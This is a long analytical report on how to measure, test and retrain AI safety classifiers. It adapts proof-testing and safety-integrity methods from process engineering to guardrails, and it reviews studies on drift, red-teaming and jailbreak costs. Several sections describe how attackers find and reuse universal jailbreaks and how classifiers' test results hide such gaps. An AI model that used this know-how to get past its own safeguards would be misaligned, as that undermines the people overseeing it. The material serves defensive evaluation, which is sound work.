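The original guardrail caught 152 of the 357 harmful messages in the gambling test set (42.6%) and missed 205. It also flagged 71 of the 399 harmless messages (17.8%). F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful messages caught, FP the number of harmless messages flagged and FN the number of harmful messages missed. The guardrail's F1 is therefore 304/580, or 52.4%.

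The same F1 score can result from very different errors. On role play, the original version scored a respectable 84.1 and caught 97.4% of the harmful requests, but it also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones, which would make the product useless to anyone writing fiction with it. F1 also depends on the mix of messages in the test set. About two thirds of the role play messages were harmful. If only 1% had been, the guardrail would have had an F1 of about 3 with the same two error rates. Separate limits on the two error rates, as in the previous section's invented standard, avoid both problems.

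For the false territorial claims, the paper reports only an F1 score of 21.6. With that score on a test set of 2,034 harmful and 1,795 harmless messages, the guardrail must have caught between 12% and 23% of the harmful messages, whatever its false-alarm rate.

Ming and colleagues built the test sets largely from the guardrail's known failures, both harmful messages it had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. The guardrail therefore looks worse on these sets than it is on average, and the miss rates do not apply to Sangfor's traffic as a whole. The tests can be used to confirm that a weakness exists and to check whether an update has fixed it, but not to estimate how many gambling requests got through in April.

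Whether the original version lost performance is also debatable. The requests in classical Chinese were clearly new inputs, but the guardrail could never recognise false territorial claims, and it was no worse at this in June than in March. Eight guardrails from other developers scored between 0 and 27 on the same test, which Ming and colleagues interpret as a blind spot. However, part of the gap may be a difference in rules. Sangfor's harm categories follow the content rules of the country where customers use the product, while a developer whose policy does not forbid mistaken claims about territory would have no reason to flag them.

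### How fast Sangfor closes a gap

Sangfor's staff used to label examples, retrain the guardrail, inspect its errors and start again, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Under the new system, they spend about two hours confirming a threat and describing it with at least 30 examples. Language models then write around 4,000 harmful and harmless training messages, and automated checks discard flawed ones and favour those that the current guardrail gets wrong. After retraining, the system decides whether the guardrail is good enough to release. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 when the guardrail needs an extra round of training.

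The system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training models), and handed the problem back to Sangfor's staff. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the language models that write the training messages, which are weak in such languages.

The 16 to 24 hours begin only when staff confirm a threat, which can be long after the first harmful message gets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 messages of a new harmful type arrive each day, the guardrail misses all of them, and a customer complains after 20 days, when 1,000 have got through. A 16-hour update lets through another 33, compared with 188 for a 90-hour update. Finding the problem a week earlier would prevent more than twice as many misses as the faster update does. Detecting new threats is also hard to automate. A rival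 system that retrains when inputs look statistically unusual never reacted to the false territorial claims or the dangerous advice, because those messages looked statistically normal.

Sangfor has a commercial interest in these results. Two of the eight authors work at the company, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The team also chose which six threats to present. But it has published the test sets, and the updated guardrail scored between 92 and 97 on three further sets that the team reproduced from other researchers' attacks.

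### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech from different years. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and included two commercial moderation services. In the first experiment, the models classified Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, the F1 score for hateful posts was lower at the end of that period than at the start, and GPT-4o's fell from 76 to 60.

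The paper attributes the decline to changes in language, such as "gammon", once only a kind of ham and now also a political insult. Its results suggest another cause, a drop in the share of hateful posts in the sample. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post, and its scores on the harmless posts imply that the hateful share fell from roughly half in 2017 to roughly 30% in 2022. Since F1 depends on that share, it would have fallen even if the models had made errors at the same rates. GPT-4o's scores imply that it missed about 20% of hateful posts in both years, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 30% to 36%. FLAN-T5-large did get worse at finding hate speech, with its miss rate rising from about 22% to 32%. The experiment therefore mixes a change in P(y), the share of hateful posts, with whatever changed in the language.

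The second experiment avoided this problem. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one had a recently coined word in place of an older word with the same meaning. Both sentences in a pair therefore had the same correct label, but six of the 20 models labelled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% and Google's Perspective API, a moderation service, in 3%.

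Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings in these experiments with those on four hate speech benchmarks whose contents do not change. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks are unreliable predictors of performance over time. With only 20 models, however, every 90% confidence interval included zero and some positive values, so the data do not rule out some predictive value, though only two of the eight intervals extended above 0.3.

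### Moving a guardrail to another domain

A company can also cause a sudden shift by using an existing guardrail in a new product. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. They collected more than 150 policy documents, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write messages that broke each rule along with similar messages that did not.

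The results varied widely, even within a single platform. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the harmful messages about cybersecurity but only 4% of those that broke rules derived from the EU AI Act. Under Instagram's rules, the guardrails' average F1 was 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. Across social media as a whole, they missed 52% of harmful messages on average, and about 30% of their flags were wrong on a test set in which half the messages were harmful.

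Newer versions of Llama Guard were better overall but not in every category. The average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29 in the first version to 61 in the fourth, but F1 for hate speech fell from 78 in the third version to 73 in the fourth.

Some of the authors work at Virtue AI, which sells AI security products. The messages are also synthetic, so the miss rates may differ on real traffic. A low score may only mean that the guardrail's developer never intended it for that domain. For instance, OpenAI's older text moderation service scored zero on finance and law, probably because its categories cover hate, violence and similar content rather than insider trading or forged evidence. A bank that used it to screen for financial crime would still have an ineffective barrier from the first day.

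## What does an adapting attacker do to a measured failure rate?

Most of the shifts in the previous section are unintentional. An attacker causes one on purpose, by trying different versions of a harmful message until one passes and then reusing it. Gas pressure does not adjust to a valve's weaknesses, so engineers can often treat demands on the valve as random and independent of each other. An attacker's messages are not random or independent, because each one depends on the results of earlier ones.

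### One gap, used repeatedly

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misses 10 of 1,000 harmful messages drawn at random from past traffic, a miss rate of 1%. An attacker then starts sending variations of a harmful request. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

This is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker who learns something from each refusal will need fewer.

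Suppose the attacker's hundredth message gets through because of a feature that can be added to any message, and the attacker adds it to every message after that. Of the attacker's first 1,000 messages, 901 get through, an effective miss rate of 90%. Of the first 10,000, 99% get through. If the company then repeats its test on its original 1,000 test messages, it will still measure a miss rate of 1%.

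The measured rate also doesn't show whether an attacker can reuse the misses. Two classifiers might each miss ten of 1,000 test messages. The first classifier's misses might be unrelated, and it would catch each one if the sender changed a word. The second's might all share a feature that would get any request past the classifier. The two would perform equally well on random traffic, but the second would be nearly useless against someone who finds the feature. Test reports should therefore include the missed messages as well as their number, although these won't reveal a gap that no test message touches.

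In terms of Pai's sum over inputs, from the first section, an attacker can choose the probabilities Pr(x). The worst case is

$$\max_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)$$

which equals 1 as soon as the classifier gets a single harmful input wrong. By this measure almost every classifier fails completely, so it can't distinguish a good one from a bad one. What does differ between classifiers is how hard it is to find an input that passes, and how much harm the attacker can do with it.

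### The first Constitutional Classifiers study

Red teaming is testing by people who try to defeat a system. Its result depends on the testers' skill, time and pay as well as on the system, whereas the result of a firewater pump test should depend only on the pump.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming test of the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers. Participants looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a report. They had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. The researchers estimated from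 usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product. The paper also describes a practical version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. This version cut the success rate of a fixed collection of attacks from 86% to below 5%, but the red teamers spent their thousands of hours attacking only the prototype.

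One report of an apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error, which let up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier, which is fair when measuring the classifier alone. A test of the barrier would count it as a failure, because forbidden text reached the user.

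Later attackers did better. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak that a bounty programme found against the first generation of classifiers, and further testing found more.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamed four systems. The first was a version of the older design, which checks prompts and answers separately. Attackers found ways to exploit this separation. The three newer systems check each answer together with its prompt. The last of them starts with a check that takes little compute, using the language model's internal activity, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier.

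The table shows the results. A serious finding is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious findings | Red teamers' queries | Findings per thousand queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
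| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported that finding them took 27 hours on average. The threshold is one likely reason for the contrast with the 2025 study, since this version refused 0.073% of live traffic and the prototype refused 44%.

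About 1,736 hours of red teaming produced one serious finding against the production version, which took 30 hours and worked on six or seven of the eight questions. The rate of 0.005 serious findings per thousand queries is not a miss rate, because most of the queries were failed attempts or steps towards an attack, and a single finding can yield answers to many questions.

These results show that the older design had serious weaknesses and that this group of attackers needed tens of hours to defeat the newer ones. They are weaker evidence that the production version is the best of the four. If it were as easy to break as the older design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious findings on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage version, that chance would be almost half.

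The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. The systems also guarded different language models. Some of these changes probably made the attackers more effective, while the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged participants from reporting it.

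A bigger limitation is that when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, this is evidence only about attackers like its participants, and a well-funded group may do better. According to a footnote, no one in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage version that worked on all eight questions, but expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

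Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025, in a trial of the production version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic presents this rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the 2025 study, but it is only about a third lower than the rate of the older design in the table. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the production version.

### Effort, findings and repair time

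**Effort to the first serious failure**, measured in hours or money, most directly addresses the problem that an attacker can reuse a gap once they find it. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute still broke every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not have shown this progress.

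FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak elements, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. In July 2026 FAR.AI found one for under $300 on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

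These prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert attackers who learned from their successes found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Each price also applies only to the version tested. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to avoid false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology. The July result for biology therefore describes an earlier set of safeguards, and only a new test could show whether the price has changed.

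**Findings per thousand attempts** counts every finding, so it can compare two versions even when attackers break both. But if attackers switch to a tool that doubles the number of queries without producing more findings, the rate halves although the classifier is no better. The figure is most useful when the same people attack both versions under the same rules, and the owner should also report the hours attackers spent.

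Both measures depend on what counts as serious, and Anthropic and FAR.AI use different cut-offs, so nobody can convert the 30 hours in one study into dollars in the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes grading jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to obtain. Anthropic is drafting a common scale based on these criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

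**Time to repair** matters because a successful attack can spread. According to the same announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. The 19-day suspension included talks with the government, whereas Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours per update cover only engineering.

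Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on routine coding. That rate again applies to a known attack, and the next attacker will try a different one.

Repair time should also include the period before the company hears of a gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Cooperation sometimes works, though. FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 and worked with both developers to reduce the risk.

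Search time and repair time can be combined in the same way as for equipment that fails and gets repaired. If attackers need a time T_f to find a gap, and the owner needs T_r to notice and close it, the share of time during which a gap is open is

$$\frac{T_r}{T_f + T_r}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that attackers take 30 days to find a gap and defenders take 10 days to close it. A gap is then open 25% of the time. Doubling the search time to 60 days reduces this to 14%, as does halving the repair time to 5 days. This calculation assumes that attackers look for one gap at a time and start again after each repair. Attackers who keep several gaps in reserve would have one open more of the time.

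### What offshore security already does

Offshore companies also face attackers who adapt, and PSA's memorandum has an appendix on security. The barrier functions it lists include deterring, detecting and delaying an attack, responding to it and restoring normal operation. Its example specifies the attackers as three people with limited knowledge but high motivation who try to break into a supply base and put explosives in a basket bound for an offshore installation. A red-team result needs a similar description of the attackers, because "no serious finding" means little unless the reader knows their skills, tools and budget.

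PSA also explains balanced security, a principle from a Norwegian defence handbook. Together, the security measures must delay an intruder for longer than the response time, and doors, walls and windows should resist intruders equally well. For a classifier, the delay is the time an attacker spends searching for a gap. The search produces blocked messages, which give the owner a chance to respond before the attacker finds one. Suppose the company in the invented example suspends any account after 20 flagged messages. The attacker then has an 18% chance of finding the gap with one account, but a 63% chance with five, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

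Equal resistance matters for classifiers as well. FAR.AI needed $58 to find an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject, but only $24 to find one that worked for cyberattacks alone. In the 2025 study, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. The owner should therefore report the effort an attack takes separately for each kind of harm, as it should with miss rates.

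The comparison is weakest after the first success, because anyone can copy a prompt that works, whereas climbing one fence doesn't get anyone past the fences at other bases. FAR.AI found the elements of some successful jailbreaks on public forums and says a person could find them there in about 15 minutes. Effort to the first failure therefore measures only the first attacker's effort, and later attackers may need almost none until the owner fixes the vulnerability.

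The invented standard in the second section limits the miss rate on disguised messages to 25%, which has the same weakness as any rate measured on a fixed set. The community could also require that two experienced outside testers, each working for 40 hours with automated tools, find no reusable way to get most grooming messages through. If anyone did find one, the barrier owner would have 48 hours to fix it and would have to hold first messages from adults to children until it was fixed.

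## How often should a classifier be tested, and what does the test miss?

The invented standard in the second section requires a test for misses every month and a test against attacks every quarter, but doesn't justify either interval. Process engineers calculate test intervals from how often the equipment breaks and how low its probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be. Several of their formula's assumptions don't hold for a classifier, but an adapted version is still useful.

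### How engineers set the interval for a valve

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal failures that stay hidden in normal operation. Suppose hidden faults appear in a shutdown valve at a constant rate λ. The chance that the valve has failed by a time *t* after its last test is

$$\text{PFD}(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

The approximation works while λt is below about 0.1. Averaging it over the interval τ between tests gives the λτ/2 mentioned in the first section:

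$$\text{PFD}_{avg} = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

The factor of one half appears because a fault occurs, on average, midway between two tests and so stays hidden for half the interval. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, give the example of a safety system with 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ hidden dangerous faults per hour, or about one in 71 years. Its average PFD is 0.007 if it is tested every year (8,760 hours) and 0.014 if it is tested every two years.

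The longer interval lowers this system's safety integrity level (SIL) by one. The standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 use four levels to grade how reliable a safety function must be. Each level has two definitions, depending on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Low demand: average PFD | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
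| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A low-demand safety function faces at most one demand a year. SIL 2 requires such a function to fail on fewer than one demand in 100, and SIL 1 on fewer than one in ten. Green and Bell's system meets SIL 2 if it is tested every year, but only SIL 1 if it is tested every two years.

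### Tests that overlook some faults

The formula assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that such a test must match the conditions of a real demand and reveal every hidden fault without causing new ones, and that the repair must leave the equipment as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons why proof tests are incomplete in practice. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it. Other parts can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, or without exposing workers to high pressure or toxic material. Sometimes the test method is inadequate, for instance when nobody checks that a valve closes fully.

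Proof-test coverage, *C*, is the fraction of hidden dangerous failures that a test would reveal. The rest stay hidden until an overhaul, a replacement or a real demand. If the equipment runs for a time *T* before a full overhaul or replacement, then

$$\text{PFD}_{avg} \approx \frac{C\lambda\tau}{2} + \frac{(1-C)\lambda T}{2}$$

Suppose the yearly test of Green and Bell's system has a coverage of 70%, and the system runs for ten years. The first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.021, so the average PFD is 0.026. The system now meets only SIL 1, even if it passes its test every year. More frequent tests would hardly help, because they reduce only the first term.

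HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* makes the same point with a valve that fails 0.016 times a year and gets a full test every four years. Its PFD is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, in which the valve moves only part of the way, reduces the PFD to 0.015. Repeating the partial test every hour would reduce it only to 0.014, because the partial test can't reveal some faults.

### Which assumptions fail for a classifier

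Engineers treat the fault rate λ as constant and estimate it from many identical devices. In one of Green and Bell's examples, 750 devices had 14 dangerous failures in ten years. A company usually has one classifier, whose misses depend on that company's traffic. The miss rate may barely change for months and then jump in a day when a new jailbreak spreads.

In the standards, the average PFD is the share of time during which a function is unavailable. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that software can be available and still give a wrong answer. By the standards' definition, a classifier that never crashes has an average PFD of zero, however many harmful messages it misses. Its miss rate corresponds instead to the chance of a wrong result on each demand. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats that chance as constant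 over time, which is reasonable for software with stable inputs but not for a content filter.

The original formula still suits faults that switch off screening altogether. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer accidentally disconnects a chat feature from the filter once every two years on average. If the company sends a test message through the feature every month, the feature will be unscreened about 2% of the time. A weekly test message reduces this to 0.5%.

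A valve that passes a perfect test is known to be working, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) returns to zero, but a classifier that passes with a 4% miss rate still has that miss rate the next day. Only a fix, such as retraining, can lower it, and the fix may be incomplete.

In low-demand operation, a proof test is meant to find a fault before a real demand occurs. HSE therefore advises keeping the demand rate multiplied by the test interval far below 1. For the invented community, with 1,000 harmful messages a day and a test every month, that product is about 30,000. Monthly tests can't find a new weakness before the next harmful message arrives, but they can limit how long the weakness lasts.

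The high-demand definition doesn't suit this classifier either, because its levels are meant for functions whose failure could lead to a serious accident, and a single missed fraud message is rarely that serious. If the community's classifier misses 10% of harmful messages, about four get through every hour, which is roughly 400,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

A low miss rate alone doesn't qualify a classifier for a SIL, because the standards also recommend development methods for safety software at each level. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, criticise IEC 61508 for recommending these methods without requiring anyone to demonstrate the software's reliability. A classifier's standard should simply give its miss rate and the expected number of misses.

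### Choosing an interval when the miss rate rises

Suppose that a classifier has a miss rate of *m*₀ just after retraining, and that the rate then rises by *r* each month. If the company tests and retrains it every τ months, and each retraining restores the original rate, the average miss rate is

$$m_{avg} = m_0 + \frac{r\tau}{2}$$

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of harmful messages just after retraining, and this rate rises by one percentage point a month. If the average miss rate must not exceed 5%, the company can wait up to six months between rounds of testing and retraining, but by the end of that time the classifier misses 8% of harmful messages. To keep the rate from ever exceeding 5%, the company must test and retrain every three months.

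Coverage can be added as for the valve. Suppose the test set reveals only 60% of the drift, retraining fixes only what the test reveals, and the rest accumulates until the company builds a new test set after *T* months. The average is then

$$m_{avg} = m_0 + \frac{Cr\tau}{2} + \frac{(1-C)rT}{2}$$

The table shows the result for *T* = 24 months.

| Interval (invented example) | Average miss rate, 100% coverage | Average miss rate, 60% coverage |
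|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| 3 months | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| 6 months | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| 12 months | 8.0% | 10.4% |

With 60% coverage, no test interval meets the 5% limit, because the undetected drift alone adds an average of 4.8 points to the original 2%. The owner would not see this in the results. After 24 months of six-monthly tests, the last test would show a miss rate of 5.6%, while the true rate would be 15.2%.

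The company could meet the limit by testing monthly and building a new test set every year, which would bring the average down to 4.7%. Alternatively, it could keep the 24-month schedule and improve the test set, which would need at least 79% coverage with monthly tests.

Green and Bell recommend recording the condition of equipment both before any repair ("as found") and after it ("as left"). Each test of a classifier should therefore measure the miss rate on recent messages before retraining (as found) and again afterwards (as left). A team that retrains first and tests only the new version will not learn how many harmful messages the old one was missing.

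### A measured decline

The straight line in the invented example is a simplification. *From Competition to Collaboration* includes a measured curve for the Stack Exchange classifier mentioned in the third section. The researchers trained the classifier on three months of questions from 2024 and then tested it every week for a year. It predicted which questions would attract many views, so the curve illustrates drift in general rather than a rising miss rate for harmful content.

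The paper measures performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier has an ROC-AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Without retraining, the classifier's ROC-AUC fell over 52 weeks from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is slightly worse than chance.

Another version, retrained every 13 weeks, can be used to test the straight-line method. A fall from 0.76 to 0.45 in a year is about 0.006 a week, so if each retraining restored a score of 0.76, the formula would predict an average of about 0.72 over 13-week intervals. Retraining actually raised the score to around 0.80, but the score was between 0.65 and 0.70 for most of the year. Much of each gain must have disappeared faster than 0.006 a week. An owner should therefore measure the decline at several points within an interval rather than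 divide a year's loss by 52.

ROC-AUC can't be converted into a miss rate, because it covers all possible thresholds and a barrier uses only one. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months gives a more direct figure. At a fixed threshold, its miss rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month on average, not far from the invented rate.

They also compared retraining intervals, using a detector that started with only one week of labelled data. With human labels for all new prompts, the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.3% was 0.2% for weekly or monthly retraining and 0.4% for retraining every two months. When the detector learned from its own decisions instead, it missed 2.7% with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% with retraining every two months, and a detector that was never retrained also missed 4.5%. The researchers ran each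 comparison only once, so small differences mean little, but the quality of the labels clearly mattered more than the interval. A company that sets a retraining schedule without checking what each retraining achieves may get no benefit from it.

### How many messages a test needs

A short interval is of little use if each test is too small to show a change. The simplest calculation asks how many harmful messages a classifier must catch in a row to support a claim about its miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the company needs

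$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05$$

The table gives the smallest test for three limits. For tests without failures at 95% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood list nearly the same numbers, rounded to 30, 300 and 3,000.

| Claimed miss rate | No misses, 95% confidence | One miss, 95% confidence | No misses, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 4,603 |

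These are minimum sizes, and a good classifier can easily fail such a test. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 messages, even though that rate is half the 1% limit. A larger test that permits a few misses is fairer. The minimum sizes also apply to each category separately, so 299 fraud messages provide no evidence about grooming.

Detecting a small rise takes even more messages. In the invented example, the miss rate goes from 2% to 3% in the first month. With 400 test messages, that means about 12 misses instead of 8, a difference that often arises by chance. The company would need about 1,400 messages to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. After six months, 400 messages would be plenty, because an increase from 8 misses to about 32 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

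Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the calculation requires future inputs to have the same distribution as the tested ones, not just a similar one. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Its operating records never contain that combination, so they show no failures. In a new application where the combination occasionally occurs, the software will fail, even though all other inputs are the same as before. A universal jailbreak has a similar effect on a filter.

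However, Ladkin (2015) argues in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* that the numbers can be valid even if some inputs are more likely than others. He compares a test to drawing balls from an urn, where the draws must be random and the contents must stay the same. The company can therefore test on its normal mix of common and rare messages if it samples them randomly. A 95% claim based on January's messages applies to February only if the mix hasn't changed.

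The tester must also recognise every failure, which becomes difficult at very low miss rates. In a test of 2,995 messages that allows no misses, one harmless message mislabelled as a threat can make the classifier fail. If the labellers mark a missed threat as harmless, the test does not count the miss.

### What lowers a test's coverage

**Stale test messages** are the most obvious problem. Starting the same pump every week is informative because the pump may have broken since the last test. Repeating an old test on a classifier can reveal a wrong version or an altered threshold, but not a change in the traffic. The Sangfor guardrail's nearly flat benchmark results showed how much an old test set can miss.

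**Leaked test sets** make a classifier look better than it is. If its developers trained it on the test messages, or on close copies, its score may reflect memorization. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen prompts, its F1 was 0.000, so it caught none of the harmful ones. Leakage may not fully explain the drop, because protectai-v2 is designed to detect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, and the unseen set contained ordinary harmful requests.

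Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall result, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The gap for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points.

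Young suspects that some guardrails had seen the public prompts in training, but the comparison can't prove it. Many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as academic research or corporate work, so they may simply have been harder. The mix also differed, with 135 of the 145 new prompts being harmful. An owner who suspects a leak could write new messages that closely match the old ones in subject, style and difficulty. A large gap in performance between the two sets would be stronger evidence of memorisation.

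Companies can also leak test messages into their own training data. When a classifier misses a test message, the engineers will want to train the classifier on it. If they do, they should remove the message and its close variants from the test set, or the next result will partly measure memorization. Like HSE's powder canister, the message can't be reused in the next test.

A test that omits a category of attack can miss failures even when every test message is new. The regularly retrained detector from Piet and colleagues did well on the handwritten jailbreaks in its own dataset. When the researchers tried two kinds of automatically generated attack, AutoDAN and GCG, the detector caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers. Weekly tests on handwritten jailbreaks would not have revealed this weakness.

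Rausand and Lundteigen estimate a valve test's coverage by multiplying each failure type's share of all failures by the chance that the test reveals that type, then adding the results. A classifier's owner can do the same with types of drift. The table shows how the invented classifier's coverage could come to 60%.

| Source of new misses (invented) | Share of drift | Revealed by the test | Contribution to coverage |
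|---|---|---|---|
| New slang | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| New disguises | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Languages new to the service | 20% | 45% | 9% |
| Text inside images | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% |

Engineers can estimate a valve test's coverage, the share of failures it reveals, from databases of past failures. The owner of a classifier could start with misses found in other ways, such as through user complaints, and check how many the test set would have revealed. If the test set contained nothing similar to 20 of the last 50 misses, its coverage would be about 60%. This estimate is probably too high, because some harmful messages lead to no complaint and have no counterpart in the test set. A sample of live traffic would give a better estimate.

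### Fixed dates or events?

Tests at fixed intervals catch gradual changes that nobody has noticed. The company runs an event-triggered test after something that could have changed the miss rate suddenly, such as a new model version, a rule change, a violent attack in the news or a jailbreak spreading online. It can respond within days, but only if someone notices the event and recognises its importance.

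In this invented example, one sudden change occurs at a random time in each six-month period and raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points until the company finds and fixes it. The table shows how much these changes add to the average miss rate, assuming that staff notice half of them immediately, the next test reveals the rest, and repairs are immediate.

| Testing plan (invented example) | Added to the average miss rate |
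|---|---|
| Every six months | 5.0 points |
| Every six months, plus after noticed events | 2.5 points |
| Every month | 0.8 points |
| Every month, plus after noticed events | 0.4 points |

Monthly tests do better here than six-monthly tests with event triggers, because an event that staff miss can keep causing harm for months. Event triggers would be more valuable if staff noticed nearly all the events. Triggers help little with slow changes in slang, which rarely produce a single event. A sensible standard therefore sets a maximum interval between tests and lists the events that require an earlier one.

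An event-triggered test must include messages related to the event. After a jailbreak starts to spread, the owner needs harmful requests that use it. The owner also needs harmless messages that resemble those requests, because a hurried fix may raise the false-alarm rate.

The maximum test interval should change with operating experience. A guideline by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, on maintaining safety integrity levels during operation covers such changes. Green and Bell advise engineers to compare the failures they observe with the rate they assumed, but generally to revise the assumption only if the equipment performs worse. Suppose the invented classifier, tested with full coverage, has an as-found miss rate of 11% after six months instead of the expected 8%. The rate has risen by 1.5 percentage points a month, so the longest interval that keeps the average at 5% is now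 four months. If the test had instead found 6%, the owner should wait for several similar results before lengthening the interval, because one period with few misses is weak evidence that the next will be similar.

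## How can an operator estimate what a classifier misses?

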